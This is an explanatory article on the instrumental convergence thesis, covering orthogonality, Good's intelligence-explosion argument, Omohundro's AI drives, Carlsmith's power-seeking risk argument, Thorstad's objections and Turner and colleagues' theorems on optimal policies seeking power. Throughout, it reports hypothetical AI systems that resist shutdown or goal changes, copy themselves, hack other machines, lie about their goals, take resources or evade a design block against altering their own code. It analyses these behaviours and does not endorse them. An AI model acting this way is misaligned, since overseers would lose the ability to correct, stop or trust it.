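# The instrumental convergence thesis and the intelligence explosion

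## Goals, means and the idea of an intelligence explosion

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) that agents with very different goals would find many of the same means useful, including staying in existence, gathering resources and becoming more intelligent. An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in AI capability that occurs because AI systems help build better ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual wording in 2012, and the statistician I. J. Good had described the explosion in 1965. The two ideas are connected because becoming more intelligent is one of the shared means. If greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, then an AI system that could raise its own intelligence would have a reason to do so, whatever its designers had built it for.

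### Final and instrumental goals

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person or a computer program. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve another goal. Money is a familiar example of an instrumental goal, since most people want it for what it buys.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the tax return as an example of a means to many different ends. Hardly anyone values a completed return for itself, but people with very different lives all file one because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most of the other things they want. An observer who knows only that a woman lives in a modern society could therefore guess that she will file, without knowing what she cares about most.

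Most arguments about what an advanced artificial agent would do treat it as maximizing expected utility. The model comes from decision theory, the formal study of choice, and it has two ingredients. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and this is where the agent's final goals go. A set of probabilities represents its beliefs about what each action would bring about. The expected utility of an action *a* is then the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

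EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its utility function does not need to include instrumental goals. For example, filing a tax return has high expected utility because it makes the outcomes the agent values more likely.

An agent that maximizes expected utility may keep working even after it has almost certainly met its goal, as one of Bostrom's examples shows. In it, an agent's only final goal is to make 32 paperclips, with a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the agent makes them and estimates a 99 percent probability that all 32 meet the specification, so its expected utility is 0.99 (the figures here are only for illustration). If checking the paperclips and replacing any faulty ones would raise that to 0.999, the agent checks them, and then checks again. Each round adds less than the one before, and a person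 would have decided long ago that the job was good enough, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

People fit this model badly. Bostrom notes that human goals can be inconsistent and that we often do not know precisely what ours are. How well an AI system fits depends on how its developers made it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out that a programmer who builds a system on decision theory can write the utility function directly. When a system is produced by learning, its designers choose the starting state, the learning algorithm and what to reward, but they do not directly control the result. Today's leading AI systems are produced by learning. Chalmers also adopts the working assumption that advanced AI has goals and preferences, while acknowledging that this may be anthropomorphic. A theorem about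 expected-utility maximizers therefore applies to a real system only to the extent that separate evidence shows the system behaves like one.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The term does not cover wisdom, or good judgement about what is worth wanting. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence, in this sense, could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position along one axis does not determine its position along a perpendicular axis. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. According to the thesis, such a system could be far more intelligent than any human.

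Bostrom argues that high intelligence would not necessarily lead an agent to reject a pointless goal such as counting sand. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony on a future Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his argument requires only that the man could still be an excellent planner, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts, and fully grasping them motivates anyone who does, an agent could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

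This reply works partly by definition, and it leaves some of the disagreement unresolved. Chalmers frames the rest as a dispute between David Hume, who thought a perfectly rational being could have any values, and Immanuel Kant, who thought some values are more rational than others and a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also be an explosion of morality. Chalmers leans towards Hume without claiming certainty. It remains unclear whether a mind can become superhuman at planning without acquiring the rest of what Kant meant by reason.

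None of this shows which goals are likely. Bostrom writes in a note that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent system some chosen goal might be very hard in practice. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), is more explicit. It presents the thesis as the claim that the space of possible designs contains at least one agent for each workable goal. Which agents researchers will want to build, or will build by mistake, is a separate question.

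Read this way, the thesis rules out only claims of inevitability, such as the claim that any AI would, on reflection, stop valuing paperclips and come to value all sapient life. Arbital concludes from it that people could build a benevolent AI, but that if they tried and failed, the AI would not become benevolent on its own.

Arbital also distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that an agent with a given goal is possible, from a strong form, that such an agent need be no more complicated or defective than the goal requires. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in the online text of *General Purpose Intelligence*. He claims that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goals, provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The second condition addresses Bostrom's example of a mind that urgently wants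 to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. A critic replied in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* that Armstrong argues only against an overly strong rival view, that every superintelligence humans design would have one of a small set of goals. The complaint has some merit, since someone could accept that almost any goal is possible and still hold that the methods developers use lead to a fairly narrow range of goals.

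Bostrom also conjectures, separately from the orthogonality thesis, that it is probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. He wrote that in 2012, before developers began to train their leading systems on enormous quantities of human writing. Whether it still holds is an engineering question that the orthogonality thesis cannot settle.

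### Good's argument

Good had tried the idea out before he published the famous version. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby. People would educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine, and he expected an explosive development in science at that point. The argument that later writers quote appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With its unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

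1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be a better designer than any human being, and could design better machines than any human being could.
4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, then it could design a machine better than itself.
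5. The new machine would be a better designer still, so the step repeats.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Chalmers and others omit this condition when they quote him. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept it when he reproduced the passage in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*. Vinge also included Good's forecast, which proved wrong, that such a machine would more probably than not be built before the end of the twentieth century. Good was not alarmist about this prospect, and he opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

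Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition. The argument depends mainly on step 5, which requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer. The result is an explosion, since after 49 generations the latest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who began the series, provided intelligence can be measured on a scale that makes such comparisons meaningful. If returns diminish instead, so that a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the gains never stop but their total never exceeds about 21 percent. That series is not an explosion, even though each machine still designs a better one.

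Chalmers finds proportionality plausible because small differences in ability among human designers seem to make large differences to what they design. His example is Alan Turing and the computer. The example is suggestive, but it compares people who drew on the same earlier discoveries, and it only weakly supports a claim about dozens of generations of machines.

He is more persuasive in showing that the argument doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It is enough that some ability amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can make systems with even more, and that other abilities we care about increase along with it. His candidate for the self-amplifying ability is programming skill. Whether skill at science or diplomacy would increase with it has to be investigated case by case.

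### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

The loop in Good's argument is usually called recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Toby Ord (2026) uses the term very broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He applies it both to systems that rewrite their own files and to systems that build entirely new ones. He also includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work, cases where AI does everything, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In this sense, an intelligence explosion is one possible result of recursive self-improvement, the one in which capability escalates rapidly.

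In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) define recursive self-improvement more strictly. A system must improve its capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. They borrow a distinction between weak recursive self-improvement, which works within a fixed method and has diminishing returns, and the strong kind, which improves the method itself. Their review of current systems finds that most autonomous loops level off after a short run and that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong kind.

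Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on the definition. It has begun in Ord's broad sense, since AI systems help write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them, but not in the strong sense. The broad sense is more useful for thinking about an intelligence explosion, because a team of people and AI systems can improve its methods even where the AI alone would get stuck.

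Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. It is fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades, though writers draw these lines in different places. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* uses three categories, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives as minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow. The speed matters because it limits what people can do in response. For example, a government would have time to pass a law during a ten-year takeoff but not during a ten-day one.

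Good's argument does not establish how fast an intelligence explosion would happen. When Chalmers restates it with time limits, he claims only that AI more intelligent than any human would follow human-level AI within decades, and that far more intelligent AI would follow within decades of that. He thinks "within years" would also be a reasonable guess. A person can therefore accept the argument and still expect a slow takeoff.

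### Ability and incentive

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine *could* design better machines, and that there *would* then be an explosion. This reasoning has a gap, because a machine able to design better machines might not do so. Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from exercising their capacity to create further intelligent systems. His examples include wars and energy shortages, but he considers motivational defeaters the most likely. People might decide against going further. An advanced AI might also be disinclined to create a successor, either because its designers made it so or because it was intelligent enough to see that a successor was against its interests.

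The instrumental convergence thesis gives a reason to think an AI's own incentives might drive an intelligence explosion, since greater intelligence would help achieve almost any final goal. But an explosion does not require an AI with that incentive. The companies that build AI have their own motives for improving it, and in Ord's broad sense the feedback loop can run while people make every decision. The incentive would also not be sufficient, because the returns to self-improvement might diminish too fast to sustain an explosion.

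The other question is what those incentives would lead an AI to do after an explosion had made it powerful, whoever or whatever started it. Chalmers expects that what happens in a world with superintelligent AI may depend largely on what that AI values. He adds that its values could be disastrous without being hostile. If the AI valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he would not expect humans to survive in the long run. That inference needs something like the convergence thesis, because neutrality becomes dangerous when the AI has reason to take the land and energy that people depend on, or to remove anyone who might switch it off.

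A reassuring answer to one of these questions may not be reassuring about the other. For example, an AI could decline to build a more intelligent successor because the successor might not share its goals. This would slow the intelligence explosion, but the same incentive would give the AI a reason to resist human attempts to change those goals.

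## What Bostrom's thesis claims

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea that very different goals would give an AI the same few reasons for action. Bostrom took up the idea four years later, changed its vocabulary and added many qualifications.

### From drives to instrumental reasons

Omohundro's standard example is a robot that plays chess. In a talk on the paper, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he claimed that unless its designers were very careful, such a robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It could do all this without malice, because a robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so an action that lets this happen has very low utility by the robot's own standard. More resources would also mean more or better chess. *Rational agents have universal drives*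 (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), Omohundro's later restatement, mentions money for chess books and tutors.

The 2008 paper describes six such tendencies, which Omohundro expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. The systems would try to improve themselves, and they would try to behave like the rational agents of economic theory, with their goals written out as a utility function. They would protect that function from changes and their way of measuring utility from corruption. They would also defend themselves against harm, and they would acquire resources and use them efficiently.

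Whether a system has a reason to protect its measurement of success depends on its goal. Suppose the chess robot stores the number of games it has won. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing. But a false count doesn't help a robot whose goal is to win actual games, so that robot has a reason to keep the count accurate.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom credits him with the underlying idea but avoids the word "drive" because he thinks it suggests that the goals would act on an AI as psychological drives act on a person, through a felt pull that willpower sometimes resists. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, for example, without having a drive to do it.

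Whether one calls something a "drive" or an "instrumental reason" affects what one should expect. A psychological drive can outlast its usefulness, as a taste for sugar does in people who already eat too much, while an instrumental reason disappears as soon as the means stops helping. But designers can't remove an instrumental reason by leaving it out of the utility function, because it arises from the goals that the function does contain.

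Omohundro's definition does have one advantage. It allows for the possibility that developers could counteract the tendency. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats whether they can do so as a separate step in the argument for catastrophic risk. Even if AI agents seek power by default, the argument also requires that developers would find it difficult to remove default tendencies reliably before releasing a system.

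Bostrom restated the thesis in almost the same words in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The 2012 paper referred to "many intelligent agents", while the book, as quoted in John Danaher's post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), refers to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents". "Situated" draws attention to the agent's circumstances, which the paper had already treated as important.

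### The four parts of the statement

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom claims that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, and that this is true across a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. The thesis has four parts, and someone could accept some and reject others.

Bostrom calls the range of goals "wide", which allows exceptions, and these are easy to construct. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible and one whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. Exceptions like these do little to weaken the thesis. A more serious problem is that Bostrom gives no way to measure how wide the range is. A means could help with most logically possible goals but not with most of the goals developers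 are likely to give their systems, and the second set matters more for predicting what real systems will do.

Bostrom needs means that are useful in many situations as well as for many goals. A boat is useful to almost anyone stranded on an island, whatever they want to do with their lives, but it is no use to the same people in a desert. Danaher compares convergent means to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "good tricks" in evolution, such as eyesight, which helps in nearly all environments and has evolved repeatedly in unrelated lineages. But on Danaher's account evolution has one overarching goal, so good tricks don't have to serve many different goals as Bostrom's convergent means do.

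The third part is the rise in the chance of success. Bostrom does not specify how large the rise must be, so a very small one would count. His statement also leaves out what an agent must give up to attain the means. Having a million dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but spending twenty years to get it might not. Bostrom deals with this later, as he discusses each kind of means, and the qualifications there are as important as the statement itself.

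Finally, Bostrom infers what an agent will pursue from what would help it. An agent acts on an instrumental reason only if it recognizes the reason, can act on it and has no stronger reason to do something else. Bostrom concentrates on superintelligence because, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would help it. He introduces the thesis as a claim about what "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue, but uses the weaker "many" in the formal statement.

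### Survival and its limits

Bostrom lists five categories of convergent means: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement (becoming better at reasoning), technological perfection, and resource acquisition.

Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because in many scenarios it could make success more likely if it still existed later. This holds even if its designers gave survival no value of its own and the agent has nothing like a fear of death. He claims only that such an agent would care about its survival to some degree, under a fairly wide range of conditions.

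How much an agent would care about its own survival depends on what would happen to its goal without it. If no one else is working towards the goal, stopping could mean failure. If an equally capable replacement with the same goal is ready to take over, stopping would make almost no difference. Software can copy itself exactly, so Bostrom thinks that preserving any particular copy may matter little to an advanced software agent, as long as something continues to pursue the goal. Steve Omohundro of Self-Aware Systems agrees that losing one copy among many is less serious, but he still expects each copy to protect itself, because each is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

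This qualification is not very reassuring to anyone who wants to be able to stop an AI. An agent with copies elsewhere might let an operator switch off one machine without resisting, but that would not stop the agent.

An agent has less reason to survive if its goal can be finished quickly. For example, an agent that only had to deliver a parcel by noon seems to have no reason to keep existing after that, though this depends on how certain it is that the parcel arrived. Bostrom's paperclip example below involves the same problem.

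### Better technology, and reasons not to build it

Bostrom uses "technology" to mean, at its simplest, more efficient ways of turning given inputs into outputs that the agent values. A software agent might want algorithms that let it run faster on the same hardware. An agent whose goal involves construction might want engineering methods that use less material and energy.

New technology also takes resources to obtain, learn and combine with what the agent already uses. And what counts as an improvement depends on who is judging. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but Bostrom says the handloom weavers who expected the machines to make their skills worthless may have had good instrumental reasons for opposing them. "Technological perfection" is therefore convergent only when one evaluates each technology in its social setting and by a particular agent's final values.

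Bostrom's strongest claims here are about what he calls a singleton, which in this context means a superintelligent agent that has no significant rivals or opposition and can decide global policy alone. He expects a singleton to have reason to perfect any technology that would help it shape the world, probably including self-replicating spacecraft.

Even so, a note in the paper lists reasons for a singleton to leave a technology undeveloped. It might foresee no use for the technology, or judge that developing it would take too many resources. One of its final values might forbid developing it. If the singleton was unsure of its own stability, it might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier or a collapse worse, as a world government might avoid cheap weapons of mass destruction. It might also have made a binding commitment not to build the technology. And since it has no rivals,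 it doesn't need to keep up in an arms race, which is one of the main reasons people develop technology.

### Resources

People often accumulate far more than they need to live, and much of the reason is social, since wealth brings status, mates, friends and influence. Bostrom argues that an AI without those concerns could still have reason to acquire vast resources. He calls it "entirely unwarranted" to expect that it would stop at a modest level, such as enough computers to run its own mind. With mature technology, an agent could use matter, energy, space and time for almost any purpose. It could run faster or for longer, create further minds, keep backups and build defenses. These projects could use up much more than one planet.

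Acquiring resources would also take less effort. Once an agent can build a probe that copies itself, it needs only one successful launch for that probe's descendants to gather resources across much of the observable universe, provided nobody else lives there. Extra resources would then be worth having even if they were only slightly useful. Bostrom applies this even to an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could use distant matter to build computers that work out better plans for the planet, or to surround it with stronger defenses.

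Discounting looks as if it should set a limit to this. Suppose the agent values a resource that it will obtain in *t* years at e^(−δ*t*) of what it would be worth now, where δ is the discount rate. Nothing travels faster than light, so the resources within reach grow at most as a power of *t*, and the discount factor eventually shrinks faster than that. The far future is then worth almost nothing to the agent today. Bostrom's answer is that the present cost of acquiring those resources shrinks in the same way. If a probe that the agent sends in year *t* costs *C* and gains resources worth *R* at about the same time, the present value of sending it is

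e^(−δ*t*) × (*R* − *C*)

This is positive whenever *R* is greater than *C*, however large *t* is. Discounting makes later probes matter less to the agent today, but it never makes their value negative.

Bostrom adds that this holds up to a constant factor, and the factor can be large. If each probe's gains take *d* years to arrive, *R* must be more than e^(δ*d*) times *C*. For example, if the delay is, say, 100 years, *R* must be more than about 2.7 times *C* at a discount rate of 1 percent a year, and more than about 22,000 times *C* at 10 percent. An agent that discounts steeply might never start expanding, and Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a singleton might not invest in a technology.

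Two further limits apply to agents that are not singletons. An agent that needs many resources to gather more, or to turn raw matter into something useful, may use more in expanding than it gains. An agent with equally powerful competitors may find that they have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom also concedes that if an agent is unsure whether other superintelligences exist, its reasons for acquiring resources become complicated in ways that nobody yet fully understands. His conclusion about unlimited acquisition therefore concerns a superintelligence without rivals, and does not automatically apply to an AI system that runs on rented servers among many others.

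### The agent that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom's example of an agent that wants just 32 paperclips is meant to show that an agent can seek unlimited resources without having an unlimited goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The agent never stops checking its paperclips, and it could always use more instruments to measure the wire, more computers to look for errors in the measurements and more guards to protect the paperclips while it checks.

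If each round of checks cuts the chance of failure by 90%, starting from 1 in 100, the first round raises expected utility by 0.009 and the second by 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent with a limited goal can still have a reason to keep acquiring resources.

Bostrom's conclusion requires that the agent has no better action available and that acquiring the resources has no downside that matters to the agent. A downside matters only if it affects something in the agent's utility function. Electricity bills and angry neighbors do not matter by themselves, since the agent cares only about its paperclips.

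But even a small drawback to using more resources would change the result. If the designers subtracted 0.001 from the agent's utility for each round of checks, the first round would still be worthwhile, because it gains 0.009. The second would gain only 0.0009, so the agent would stop after one round. This fix works only if the penalty covers every way of using resources that the agent might find. The drawback can also come from the agent's circumstances. An agent that is not very powerful might expect that if it seized a factory, people would switch it off and melt down the paperclips, so it would do better to leave the factory alone.

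### Three strengths of the claim

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's statement combines. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Thorstad points out that several later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone.

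Thorstad objects to the inference because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

The strength of this objection depends on what "the agent's goal" means. If it means one goal among several, Goal Realization is easy to establish, but the inference fails in the way Thorstad describes. If it means everything the agent cares about, properly weighted, the inference is much stronger, since a perfect maximizer of expected utility would take whatever means its whole utility function favored. But Goal Realization is then harder to establish, because one would have to show that gaining power raises expected utility even for many agents that give serious weight to what happens to other people.

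Joe Carlsmith has a partial reply in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He grants that most people do not devote their lives to gaining power, but thinks this is partly because their circumstances make it hard. For most people, trying to found a billion-dollar company is not worth the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars. This is good evidence that people pursue power when it takes little effort. It doesn't answer Thorstad's bank robbery case, because picking up the check harms nobody, and that case is about people who show restraint even when there is no risk of punishment.

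Thorstad's third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain means so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Ordinary people don't go nearly this far. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, so he pursues money to some degree, but far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. He thinks people don't seek such control not only because they expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

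### Where Carlsmith's argument uses convergence

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. The labels are Thorstad's.

1. **Possibility.** It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer great power, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what gaining power over people would accomplish.
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
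3. **Alignment Difficulty.** It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. **Power-Seeking.** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with a high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
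6. **Catastrophe.** This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying their probabilities gives an estimate for the whole argument. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 percent when he made the report public in April 2021. He raised it to more than 10 percent in May 2022, and he describes such figures as subjective and highly unstable.

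The first two premises are about technology and economics, and they do not need convergence. Alignment Difficulty draws on Goal Realization, because if power helps with almost everything, it would be hard to find useful goals that power doesn't help with. It also needs Goal Pursuit because it is about what systems would do, and the same is true of Power-Seeking. Thorstad argues that Disempowerment and Catastrophe need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because an AI that seeks a little more computing time than its designers intended does not threaten humanity. Whether losing human control would be a catastrophe is also partly a question about values, so it can't be answered with claims about means alone.

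Carlsmith's version of the thesis is narrower than Bostrom's. It concerns only capable, strategically aware systems that already plan toward objectives their designers did not intend. Carlsmith expects such systems, by default, to seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs. He illustrates the difference between a faulty objective and power-seeking with an AI that manages an electrical grid. The designers want it to supply two towns, but during certain storms it supplies only one. This could do serious harm, but the system is not seeking power unless it does something like hack into other computers to plan that town's supply, or resist people who try to remove it from the grid.

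Carlsmith says explicitly that the connection is empirical, not logical. The grid system might plan carefully for town A without ever considering plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training had discouraged them, or its objectives might give those plans a very low score. Carlsmith doubts it would be easy to keep the system from considering such plans, because it would understand what power could do for it and would have to consistently ignore this when planning. But he also says this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

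Thorstad replies to this kind of argument that a faulty objective is not enough for catastrophe. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody should expect it to overthrow humanity. An AI would do that only if it gave human disempowerment much too little weight, or valued something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm. He thinks writers who argue from misalignment to catastrophe have not shown that AI systems will be that misaligned.

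He is right about the size of the step, but his formulation is stronger than Carlsmith's argument needs. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power, and his fifth adds up their effects. One very capable system with the wrong goals might be enough, and so might many systems that each take a moderate amount of power. A claim about a wide range of agents gives us a reason to expect trouble without knowing which goals a system has. Anyone who drops that claim needs another reason, such as evidence about how developers train particular systems.

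### Why the thesis predicts means and not actions

Bostrom expects an agent that has a convergent reason and recognizes it to pursue the means, but he does not think its behavior is easy to predict. A superintelligence might pursue the means by a route that no human has thought of, possibly using undiscovered physics. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on superintelligence, compares AI systems to drivers with different destinations, almost all of whom need to stop for fuel at some point. An observer can predict that a driver will stop without knowing where.

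An agent can pursue a convergent means through many different actions. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include hacking, making backup copies, lying to people about one's goals and making people more reliant on AI. An agent could also earn money through honest work. This variety makes it difficult to block a convergent means by forbidding particular actions. For example, Omohundro imagines designers who give a system a revulsion to changing its own source code. The system might then build another program to do the modified computations, or add a layer of software on top of its code and change that.

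It also makes the thesis harder to test. An AI that earns money, one that steals it and one that waits for a better opportunity could all be pursuing resources, but an AI that earns money might only be doing the job it was given. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs evidence about why the system acted, such as whether it still does the same thing when money no longer helps with its task.

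## Mathematical arguments for and against convergence

Bostrom argues for convergence mainly with examples. Examples can mislead, because it is easier to think of goals that money or survival would help achieve than goals they wouldn't. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove a version of the thesis. A proof needs an exact definition of "a wide range of goals", and the main disagreement about these results is whether the researchers' definitions reflect the goals real AI systems will have.

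*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known proofs. They show that in certain environments most possible goals, counted in a particular way, favor keeping options open.

### States, actions and rewards

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the next state depends only on the current state, that action and sometimes chance. A reward function *R* assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's final goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

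Later rewards count for less. The agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 that is two steps away is worth 8.1. A patient agent has a γ close to 1. If a policy takes the agent from state *s* through the states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the value of the policy is

*R*(*s*) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …

or the average of this sum if chance plays a part. An optimal policy has the highest value of any policy, and Vmax(*s*, γ) below stands for that highest value.

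The paper's running example has a junction with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. Each of the other two leads through an entrance into a room, from which the agent cannot return to the junction. Both rooms have two states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one, and if it visits the other, it has to return to the first at the next step.

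### Power as average attainable value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power a state gives an agent, they ask how well an optimal agent could do from there, on average, across many reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[Vmax(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here E is the average over the chosen probability distribution on reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over its current state. The factor in front turns the total into something like an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

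Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state receives the same reward forever, so the power of that state is 1/2, the average of one draw. In the right-hand room the agent can settle in the better of two states, so the power there is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. The state in the left-hand room where the agent can stay has a power between these, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because the agent can collect the other state's reward only every second step.

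These figures depend on the distribution over reward functions. If we were certain that the reward function gave reward only in the shutdown state, that state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not require guessing which reward functions are likely, so they counted permutations.

### What "most" means

A permutation of a reward function keeps the same rewards but changes which states receive them. To see how the counting works, suppose an agent chooses between shutdown, which is one outcome, and a room that contains three outcomes. It can stay for ever in whichever outcome it reaches, and it is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. The four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

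There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to four outcomes. The highest reward, 4, goes to shutdown in six of them and to an outcome in the room in the other 18, so the room is the better choice in 18/24, or 3/4, of the permutations. Any four different numbers give the same count. If the four rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, whatever its shape, the probability that the room is better is also 3/4, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best and three of the four are in the room.

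Under Turner and colleagues' general definition, one quantity is ≥most another if, for every distribution over reward functions, the first is larger under at least as many permuted versions of that distribution as the second. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because the two counts can be equal.

### The two theorems

Both theorems compare the options that different states or actions leave open. Let *F*(*s*) be the set of visiting patterns available from *s*, where a pattern records how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. *F*(*s*) contains a copy of *F*(*s*′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states can turn every pattern available from *s*′ into one available from *s*. The right-hand room's set contains a copy of the left-hand room's set because the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left, and can also stay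 in the extra state.

The theorem about power is that states with more options tend to have more power. If *F*(*s*) contains a copy of *F*(*s*′), then for every γ from 0 to 1

POWER(*s*, γ) ≥most POWER(*s*′, γ)

The theorem about actions is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Let P(*s*, *a*, γ) be the probability that action *a* is optimal in state *s*. Suppose the patterns available after *a* contain a copy of those available after *a*′, and the agent can reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them. Then

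P(*s*, *a*, γ) ≥most P(*s*, *a*′, γ)

The proofs depend on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, exchanging the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right strictly better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favor going right as favor going left.

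This reasoning guarantees that the option "right" gets at least half of the votes that aren't ties, but it does not guarantee 3/4. The 3/4 in the small case comes from having three outcomes to swap with shutdown instead of one.

### Shutdown, and what the theorems leave open

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have the symmetry these theorems need. Even in their own example, the theorem about actions does not cover the choice between shutdown and a room, because the agent reaches shutdown directly but passes through an entrance to reach a room. A very impatient agent cares only about the next state, so if the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, shutdown is as likely to be its best choice as either entrance.

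They therefore prove a separate result for agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. These agents tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay forever if there are at least two other such states. They can pass through most of these states, but they cannot leave shutdown, so they tend to avoid it altogether. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most of them do not resemble the game's usual score.

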